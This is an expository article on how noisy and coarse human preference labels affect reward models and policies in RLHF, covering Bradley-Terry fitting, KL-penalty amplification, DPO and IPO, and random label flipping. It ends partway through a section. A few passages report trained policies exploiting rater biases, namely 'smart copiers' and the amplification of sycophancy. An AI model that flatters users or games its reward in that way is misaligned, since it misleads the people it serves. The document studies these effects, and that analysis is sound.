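# How noisy and coarse preference data shapes reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

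## How human comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers two at a time, a second network learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score, and the language model is then trained to write answers that score well. Developers use RLHF where no program can check an answer, as with a poem or a letter of condolence, which has no single correct version.

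The modern version of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used human comparisons of short clips to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method to build InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. Training has since become more complex. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, and automatic checks now supply the reward for much mathematical work. Reward models fitted to preferences are still used alongside these checks, as in the last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

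Raters contradict each other, and they contradict themselves when asked to repeat a comparison a few days later. The harm this does depends on how the training procedure handles contradictory labels.

### One prompt and two poems

In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert uses a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish as an example of a prompt with no right answer. He sent it to two chatbots in February 2025. Poem A rhymes neatly and has the fish dreaming of a wider world, while poem B is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory.

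A rater reads the prompt and both poems and picks A. That choice is stored as a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the one the rater preferred. The pair usually doesn't include the rater's reason.

Engineers then fit the reward model, the network that gives each answer a score. They usually start from a copy of the language model and replace its final layer, which predicts words, with a small one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this step. They had labelers rank four to nine answers at once to save reading time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

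In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The policy writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts, write the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

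R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, which is the policy before reinforcement learning. The second term penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model. Its weight β, the KL coefficient, determines how far a given difference in score can move the policy. No rater takes part in this step. InstructGPT's policy trained on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the choice between the goldfish poems affected it only through the reward model's scores.

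### Why only differences in score count

The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes its older use in rating players: each has a fixed ability, but the outcome of a game is partly chance. The stronger player sometimes loses, and many results together still give an estimate of everyone's strength. With answers in place of players, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

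P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, or equivalently so that the average of this loss over all preference pairs is as low as possible:

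loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the reward model gives both answers in a pair the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher.

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same prediction and the same loss as scores of 103 and 101. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking of answers to any one prompt. So a score of 4 for a goldfish poem and 1 for a cooking tip don't show that the poem is better, since no rater compared the two. Engineers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shift the scores so that the human-written summaries average zero. Such shifts don't change the policy's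 task either, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged.

### Why disagreement carries information

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but widening the gaps between scores changes them. How often human judgments disagree determines how large a gap should be.

Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer poem A to a poem that breaks off in its second line, and 55 of 100 prefer poem A to poem B. When a share p of raters prefers A, the average loss at a gap Δ is −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ). The slope of this curve is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero exactly where the predicted probability equals the share. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which presents the same loss for image generators, describes the fitting in these terms: the reward model's win probabilities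 move until they match the win rates in the data. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = log [p / (1 − p)]

The 90% share gives a gap of log 9, about 2.20, and the 55% share gives log (55/45), about 0.20. The broken-off poem is therefore eleven times as far below A as poem B is, although no rater gave a number. Some pipelines rescale the scores afterwards. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) normalizes the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This multiplies every gap by the same factor, so the ratio stays at eleven to one.

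If raters were perfectly consistent, their choices would not reveal how much better one poem was than another. Everyone would pick the better poem even when it was only slightly better, so a small difference in quality would produce the same 100-to-0 split as a large one. The loss would also have no minimum, because widening the gap between the two poems' scores would always reduce it a little further.

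In practice almost nobody collects 100 labels for one pair, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts RLHF with chess, where few players play many games. RLHF has about as many "players" (answers) as "games" (comparisons). The reward model therefore has to estimate the share of raters who prefer one answer to another from comparisons of similar answers. If rhymed poems beat loose ones in 55% of a few thousand comparisons, a network that treats those poems alike will settle near a reward gap of 0.20 between the two kinds, even though each label is only a yes or no. How well this works depends on whether the network groups answers by the features that raters responded to.

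When 55% of raters prefer one poem, the split has more than one possible cause. Every rater may find the poems nearly equal and choose almost at random, or 55% may love rhyme and 45% detest it. The Bradley-Terry loss gives a gap of 0.20 in both cases, but that gap fairly describes individual raters' tastes only in the first. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) addresses the second case. It uses the share of annotators who preferred each answer as a training target and fits a set of reward models to it, which can preserve the annotators' disagreement across the models. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert still lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question.

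### Four imperfections in a label

Some pairs of answers differ very little. Lambert's *Preference Data* reproduces a ChatGPT screen where he had to pick the better of two answers with almost the same content. Neither choice would have been an error. The reward gap between such answers should be near zero, and a large number of such labels should split close to evenly.

Random label noise occurs when one answer is better but the rater picks the other because of a misclick, a misreading or fatigue. These errors don't favour any kind of answer. They pull each answer's share of the votes toward 50%, which shrinks the reward gap between the answers, but the better answer still stays ahead on average, and extra labels help. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common choice of three labelers instead of one labeler's choice, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

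Collecting more labels does not correct systematic bias, in which errors favour one kind of answer. Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalize copying. Some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The trained policies became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source text, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Lambert's list of common biases includes preferences for long answers, certain formatting, a good opening and agreement with the user.

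A coarse label, even an accurate one, has too few levels to show how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic's early labelers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, and Stiennon's on a nine-point scale of confidence, but both projects reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before computing the loss. A labeler who found poem A far better therefore produced the same training label as one who barely preferred it. With many raters per pair, the share who chose each answer would recover the strength of the preference, but with one rater per pair, the original rating was the only direct evidence of it.

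### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters is the usual measure of how clean a dataset is, and it was low in the earliest language-model work. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. They attributed part of the disagreement to pairs of very similar outputs, which made up much of their data because both texts came from the same policy.

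Stiennon and colleagues switched to two-way choices. They measured agreement as how often two people preferred the same summary. They left out comparisons where either person was indifferent and ignored stated confidence, so guessing would give 50%. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labelers agreed 72% of the time.

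Later projects report similar percentages for other tasks. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe Anthropic's early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. *RMB* (2024) is a benchmark for reward models, and *HREF* (2024) is one for following instructions. *TaP* (2025) generates preference data automatically. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) covers chatbots that remember facts about their users.

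| Work | Whose choices matched | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers with each other; labelers outside the training group with each other | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, on helpfulness; on safety; on one overall preference | 69.0%; 66.5%; 61.7% |
| *RMB* | Student annotators, on helpfulness; on harmlessness | 70%; 86% |
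| *HREF* | Each of four annotators against the others | 67.0% |
| *TaP* | Pairs of annotators, 300 samples | close to 80% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Double-blind second check of 5% of pairs | around 80% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days later | 68.0% |

The higher recent figures are not evidence of progress, because the legal pairs had already passed human verification before the second check, whereas Bai and colleagues did not select crowdworkers for agreement. The difficulty of the comparison matters at least as much. Stiennon's researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from one trained policy and about 80% when they compared a machine summary with a human one. They agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, so much of their disagreement was probably due to oversight rather than taste. The wording of the question also affects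 agreement. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed least when they had to combine helpfulness and safety into one judgment, presumably because they weighed the two differently.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small repeat test with ten people and 75 comparisons. Because the same person answered each comparison twice, differences in taste between people don't affect the result, as they can in the other figures. When participants had first called an answer "slightly better", they chose the same side again in 17 of 29 cases, or 58.6%. That is too few cases to rule out random choice. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat the choice.

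These percentages measure agreement, not error. If a population splits 90 to 10 on a comparison, two raters drawn from it at random agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²); if it splits 55 to 45, they agree only 50.5% of the time. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of comparison would show about 66% agreement even if every rater labeled carefully. High agreement can also mislead. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checking whether 200 pairs were properly controlled agreed on 99.5% of them, yet Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was zero because one annotator had accepted every pair and the other all but one. Language models acting as annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but a shared bias could produce that agreement as easily as good judgment could.

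### Ties and random answers in 2017

Christiano and colleagues showed raters two clips of one to two seconds each and let them prefer one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't be compared. The researchers dropped the incomparable pairs and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. The loss on a tie is therefore lowest when the model predicts equal reward for both clips.

They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, so the predicted probability of a preference became 0.9 σ(Δ) + 0.05 instead of σ(Δ) and always stayed between 5% and 95%. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate even when the better clip is obvious, whereas in the plain Bradley-Terry model errors become very rare as the gap grows. If the gap is 10 and the rater clicks the wrong clip, the plain loss is about 10, and training will distort many other scores to reduce it. With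 the 10% allowance, the loss from the same mistake is about 3. The allowance also raises the gap implied by a 90% preference share from 2.20 to 2.83, but the gap implied by a 55% share only rises from 0.20 to 0.22. The loss functions that Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams later published contain no such term.

The games kept a true score hidden from the learner, so the researchers could compare 5,500 human labels per game with synthetic labels that always matched that score. On most games the human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, 40% fewer. The researchers named labeling errors, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labeling as possible causes of the shortfall. Two games were exceptions. In Qbert, where short clips are confusing to watch, the player trained on human labels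 never got past the first level. In Enduro, a driving game, raters consistently favoured any progress toward overtaking another car. This bias happened to help, and the resulting player outdid one trained on the true score with the standard algorithm.

Imperfect labels can affect a language model's training in three ways. The policy may barely change, writing poems like A and poems like B about as often as before, because the gap between their scores is too small. It may learn the raters' real preference but need more labels or longer training to do so. Or it may learn the wrong behaviour because the labels tend to favour something other than the better answer, in which case further training strengthens the mistake.

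## A 55 to 45 preference followed from label to behaviour

When 55 of 100 raters prefer the rhymed goldfish poem A to the looser poem B, the Bradley-Terry loss fits a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), about 0.20. How often the policy writes A after reinforcement learning depends mostly on β, the KL coefficient. At the values engineers normally use, the policy can end up writing A almost every time, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

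### From a gap of 0.20 to a share of answers

Suppose the policy can write only A or B, and the reference model writes each half the time. Let q be the share of A after training. Apart from a constant, the average reward is 0.20q. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log [π/π_ref] over the policy's own answers. Training therefore looks for the q that maximizes

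0.20 q − β [q log 2q + (1 − q) log 2(1 − q)]

The slope of this expression is 0.20 − β log [q/(1 − q)]. Setting it to zero gives q = σ(0.20/β), where σ is the logistic function. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes the same step for any number of answers and any reference model, and arrives at the standard result:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

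Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that this is the optimum by rewriting the objective as a constant minus a multiple of the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π and π* are identical.

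For the two poems, the formula makes the odds of A over B equal to (55/45) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1 it raises their odds to the tenth power. With a reference model that gives A and B equal weight, the optimal policy writes A this often:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
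| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The right-hand columns use realistic values of β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1, and *ARMOR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for reasoning, treats β = 1 as an extreme penalty.

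A penalty for leaving a 50/50 reference model can still allow a 98/2 policy because dropping an answer incurs only a small penalty when β is small. If the policy stops writing B altogether, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.069. The average reward rises by half of 0.20, or 0.10. Never writing B therefore scores better than staying at 50/50, though the best policy writes A 88% of the time. At β = 1, the penalty would be 0.69 for the same gain of 0.10. More generally, *ARMOR* notes that this form of KL divergence penalizes the policy for giving answers that the reference model finds unlikely, but not for leaving out answers that the reference model would have given.

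The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If engineers normalize the scores and the gap between the poems shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10, the optimal share of A at β = 0.1 falls from 88% to 73%.

The optimal share of poem A also depends on how often the reference model writes it. If the reference model writes A once in a hundred attempts, the optimal share is about 1% at β = 1, 7% at β = 0.1 and 36% at β = 0.05. Matching the raters' 55% would then require a β of about 0.042, compared with 1 if the reference model wrote both poems equally often. So no single β reproduces the raters' split on every prompt.

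Real training only approaches this optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, as one way to approximate it. If training stops early, the policy will be closer to the reference model than the table suggests. Training can also produce a policy that is more concentrated than the table suggests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards of 0 or 1 and argues that when a network can't represent the optimal distribution, a small β pushes it toward a handful of high-reward answers. So when a trained model shows little variety, the formula may be only part of the cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) splits the excess concentration into a part due to the objective and a part due to limited data and imperfect training. Only the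 second can vanish as data grows.

Raising β can also limit accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained models on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt. A KL coefficient of 0.04, large for that setting, delayed the collapse of training, but accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method because the policy stayed too close to the model it started from.

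### How many labels a 55% share needs

The table assumes that the reward model has learned the 55% share exactly. With n independent labels, the standard error of an observed share near 55% is about 0.5/√n. Roughly 400 labels reduce it to 2.5 percentage points, which puts 55% two standard errors from a tie.

Even then the policy's behaviour remains uncertain, because training amplifies sampling error along with the preference. With 400 labels, the range within two standard errors of 55% is 50% to 60%. At β = 0.1, the policies at those endpoints write poem A 50% and 98% of the time. With 100 labels, the range is 45% to 65%, and the policies write A 12% and 99.8% of the time.

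Each pair usually gets a single label, which has a 45% chance of recording B as the winner. Taking the majority of three labels only reduces that chance to 42.5%. The reward model also learns from comparisons of similar poems, but when a pair is unlike the rest of its data, it depends mostly on that pair's label.

A single label also leaves the size of the gap arbitrary, because the loss has no minimum when every recorded choice agrees. It keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10. A network free to fit that pair separately would push the gap toward infinity, and 45% of the time it would favour the wrong response.

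*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a stronger preference. If 80% of people prefer one answer, a few labels may all favour it, and the data then look like a 100% preference. With three labels this happens 51% of the time. The paper argues that ordinary RLHF partly avoids the problem because engineers regularize the reward model or stop its training early. The model then underfits, so the reward gap stays finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. The paper does not measure this effect. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of just 0.5 gives the preferred answer a 99.3% share, so the reward model has to underfit a single label severely for the policy to remain undecided.

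### Direct preference optimization and its remedy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model to underfit. It starts from the optimum above and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap. What remains is βh, where

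h = log [π(A)/π(B)] − log [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]

measures how far training has shifted the odds toward A. DPO puts βh into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs. When 55% of a large set of labels favour A, the loss is lowest at βh = 0.20, which gives the same 88% at β = 0.1 as RLHF.

The two methods give different results when the labels are few and unanimous. The DPO loss on a single label, −log σ(βh), keeps falling as h grows, so its optimum gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of β, the KL coefficient. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during training, which they consider one reason it overfits more easily than PPO.

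Gheshlaghi Azar's team showed this with three possible answers and three labels, in which the first answer beat the other two and the second beat the third. They ran 18,000 training steps at several values of β and repeated each run ten times. DPO always ended up giving the first answer all the probability. In real data, many answers appear only once, so they expect the opposite error to be more common, with an answer that never wins dropping to zero probability.

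Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds of winning with the plain probability of winning. Log-odds grow without limit as a preference nears certainty, so that moving from a 90% preference to 91.7% counts as much as moving from 50% to 55%. A probability can't exceed 1. For each label, IPO minimizes the squared difference

[h − 1/(2β)]²

where h is now the shift toward the winning answer. Training has a finite target, and a larger β brings the target closer to the reference model. Averaging over labels that favour A with share p gives a target of (p − 0.5)/β, so with an even reference model the optimal share of A is σ((p − 0.5)/β).

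| β | DPO, 55% of many labels | IPO, 55% of many labels | DPO, one label for A | IPO, one label for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 73% | 100% | 99.995% |

IPO exaggerates a near-tie measured from many labels much less than DPO does. It helps less when there is only one label. At β = 0.1 the policy still writes the recorded winner 99.3% of the time, and there is a 45% chance that this winner is the less popular poem. Unlike with DPO, the engineer can prevent such a strong preference by raising β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four answers and left language models to later work.

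### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues show that RLHF distorts human preferences even when the reward model represents them perfectly, so scarce labels are not the only source of exaggeration. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the policy virtually disregards a minority preference, and a split such as 51 to 49 can become 100 to 0. Some later work, including Raheja and Pochhi's survey, applies the term to training without a KL penalty, where always giving the top-scoring answer is trivially optimal. Xiao and colleagues' claim is more troubling because it covers training with the penalty.

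They identify two causes of collapse. One is a β below 1, as in the first table. They report that at β = 0.1 a preference above 70% becomes a share above 99%, though by the formula 62% is enough. The other is a lopsided reference model, which can cause collapse even at β = 1. When they sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words) and so shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer.

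That measurement compares individual texts, but many texts can express the same opinion. A long recommendation of tea may be far less probable than a short recommendation of coffee, but the policy could recommend both drinks equally often if there are enough long ways to recommend tea. A large difference in probability between two texts therefore doesn't establish that the model rarely expresses one side of a question.

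Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with −log π(y | x), so that training maximizes

average of [r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The average of the added term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability of exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. For the two poems, this gives the preferred one exactly 55%, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Xiao's team call this preference matching and prove that the only other penalties that achieve it differ by terms that leave the optimum unchanged.

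The method damaged the text when applied directly. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and without the reference model little stops the policy from producing them. One sample was a long run of the word "thank". Perplexity, which measures how hard text is for a model to predict, was 2,344 for the smaller model, against about 7 with ordinary RLHF. The researchers then restricted matching to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

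This version reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Perplexity rose slightly in both cases. Entropy fell, from 1.05 to 0.79 on Llama, although the method is meant to protect variety. The experiments also provide little evidence about amplification by a small β, because they treat the score divided by β as the true reward. The target is therefore already as sharp as that β makes it, and the reported gains mainly concern the influence of the reference model.

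Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into two separately weighted components, one rewarding variety and the other closeness to the reference model. With a weight of 1 on variety and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the policy again matches the raters' split, however small the weight on closeness. In practice, they got the best results between that setting and the ordinary penalty, because quality declined when they weighted variety too heavily.

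### When always picking the favourite is right

Exaggerating a preference is useful when there is a right answer and raters sometimes miss it. If 80% of raters identify the correct answer to a factual question, a policy that matches their split gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require a policy to match rater preferences only on prompts with no single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that if raters disagree because of random error, overweighting the majority works like a vote and removes some of the noise.

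One argument against matching in matters of taste is that it pleases fewer people than always writing the more popular style. Suppose that each user wants one goldfish poem, and that 55% of users prefer A and the rest prefer B. A policy that always writes A pleases 55% of them, while a policy that writes A 55% of the time pleases 50.5% (0.55² + 0.45²). With an 80 to 20 split, the figures are 80% and 68%. Matching does spread the disappointment more evenly, since the people who like B sometimes get it. Asking each user which style they want would please more people than either policy.

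The case for variety is stronger when one model answers a question many times. *Diverse Preference Learning* gives the example of a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reward model reflects those shares and the reference model gives each option equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 chooses the minimum wage 99.996% of the time. Millions of readers would then get the same opinion on a contested question. Answering at random in the survey's proportions would make the answers match the survey overall, but no single reader would learn that others disagree. An answer that described the split would tell each reader this, and raters could reward it.

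People who aren't concerned with representing minority preferences may still want a model to try several approaches to a problem. Slocum's team imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A policy that matches those shares has a 99.4% chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 has about a 16% chance, because it uses coordinates in only 1.7% of attempts. Their example of synonyms is less convincing. They expect RLHF to settle on one of two equally good words almost every time, but if raters are truly indifferent, the reward gap is zero and the formula keeps the reference model's mixture. Even a 51% preference for one word produces only a 60% share at β = 0.1.

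Concentration is also a drawback when the developer's goals may change. A reward often combines several qualities, such as brevity and detail, with fixed weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that at a small enough KL coefficient, the policy loses answers that would be best under different weights, unless the same answers are best under both sets of weights.

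Picking the favourite helps only when the labels favour the better answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that when raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the same reweighting can amplify that bias. If 55% of labels mistakenly favour the worse answer, a policy that matched them would give that answer 55% of the time, while the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would give it 98% of the time.

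## Preference labels flipped at random

Random errors such as misclicks shrink the majority of labels favouring an answer but don't reverse it. Researchers simulate these errors by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data usually still rank most pairs correctly. Policies trained with those reward models can do much worse, because reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates.

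### From flipped labels to smaller gaps

Suppose a share p of raters prefers poem A to poem B, and a share e of all labels flips at random. A recorded win for A comes either from a rater who preferred A and whose label survived, with probability (1 − e)p, or from a rater who preferred B and whose label flipped, with probability e(1 − p). Together these give

observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

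When each label has a 30% chance of being flipped (e = 0.3), a 90% preference appears in the data as 66% and a 55% preference as 52%. Both stay above 50% because flipping multiplies each share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, which is positive as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which corresponds to e = 0.05 because a random answer is wrong half the time.

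The table shows the reward gaps that the Bradley-Terry loss fits to these shares. The last two columns are for the 55% preference. The first of them shows how often the optimal policy writes A when the KL coefficient is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write A or B. The second shows how many labels are needed to put the observed share two standard errors from 50%.

| Labels flipped | 90% reads as (gap) | 55% reads as (gap) | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Labels needed |
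|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% (2.20) | 55% (0.20) | 88% | 400 |
| 10% | 82% (1.52) | 54% (0.16) | 83% | 625 |
| 20% | 74% (1.05) | 53% (0.12) | 77% | 1,111 |
| 30% | 66% (0.66) | 52% (0.08) | 69% | 2,500 |
| 40% | 58% (0.32) | 51% (0.04) | 60% | 10,000 |

Random flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 30% of labels flipped, the poem that breaks off in its second line is about eight times, rather than eleven times, as far below A as poem B is. Even a unanimous preference appears as 70% in the labels, so no gap can exceed log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

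Lowering β can offset much of the shrinkage, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Flipping moves the observed share closer to 50% while the sampling error of that share stays about the same, so detecting a weak preference takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 6.25 times as many at e = 0.3. With the same number of labels, more of each reward gap reflects which labels happened to flip.

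All of this assumes that errors don't depend on the content of the answers. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula with two error rates. If a share μ of wins for A is recorded as wins for B, and a share ν of wins for B is recorded as wins for A, the observed share of wins for A is ν + (1 − μ − ν)p, where p is the true share. With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a 55% preference for A appears as 43%, and collecting more labels would not correct the error.

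### How the order can fail among many answers

Under the formula, random flips preserve the order of two answers that raters compare directly. They also preserve the order of a larger set if raters compare every pair equally often, because the Bradley-Terry model then ranks answers by total wins, and the flips pull every answer's win rate toward 50% by the same factor.

When raters compare only some pairs, random flips can make the reward model rank responses in the wrong order, even with unlimited labels. Suppose poem A is truly 4 points better than a weak poem C, and raters compare the two directly. Poem B is 3 points better than C, but raters compare B only with a middling poem M, which it beats by 1.5 points. They also compare M with C, and M is better by 1.5 points. Without flips, the reward model recovers all these gaps and puts A above B.

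With 30% of labels flipped, A's 98% win rate over C appears as 69%, a gap of 0.81. The two 82% win rates linking B to C each appear as 63%, a gap of 0.52. These two gaps add up to 1.04, so B now scores higher than A. The flips shrink the single large gap more than the two moderate ones because no observed win rate can exceed 70%. Adding as many direct comparisons between A and B as there are for each of the other pairs would restore the order, but adding more labels on the original three pairs would not.

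Language-model data contain many such indirect comparisons. The effect may be weaker in practice, though, because a network links answers through shared features instead of a chain of poems.

### Accuracy under flipping

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. The lowest figure came from Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the highest from TinyLlama-1B on two other datasets. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so keeping 78.9% of the peak can mean losing most of what the model had learned. For example, a model that peaked at 70% would fall to about 55%. These results are less favourable than the paper's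 conclusion that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong.

A modest loss of accuracy is about what we would expect from the drop in the effective number of labels. If flipping 30% of the labels makes a dataset only as useful as a clean one roughly 1/6.25 its size, that is like losing about 2.6 doublings of data. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from Stiennon's team that each doubling of the summary data added 1.1% to accuracy, so the flips would lower accuracy there by about 3 points. On SafeRLHF, the dataset where extra data helped most, each doubling added 2.4% to 4.7%, which implies a loss of 6 to 12 points. In the experiments, flipping 30% of its labels reduced peak accuracy by 6% to 15%.

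As more labels were flipped, the predicted chance that the better answer would win moved toward 50% for every model and dataset, as the formula implies. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on which answer scores higher, so a gap of 0.08 counts the same as a gap of 0.20. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, the calibration error (the average distance between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were flipped. The reward models had been overconfident with the original labels, and the noise happened to reduce that overconfidence.

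Other experiments found larger losses. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained 3-billion-parameter reward models with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. On HH-RLHF's own test set, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.5% and then 60.0%. The reward model trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated set of 80,000 pairs, scored 83.9% on the benchmark RewardBench without flips, 69.4% with 20% flipped and 60.6% with 40%. The loss from flipped labels therefore depends heavily on the data and the test.

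*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied a milder kind of noise with a similar share of wrong labels. The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers to label 300,000 pairs of answers. In one version of the data, the higher-scoring answer always won. In the other, the winner was drawn at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from those in the noiseless version.

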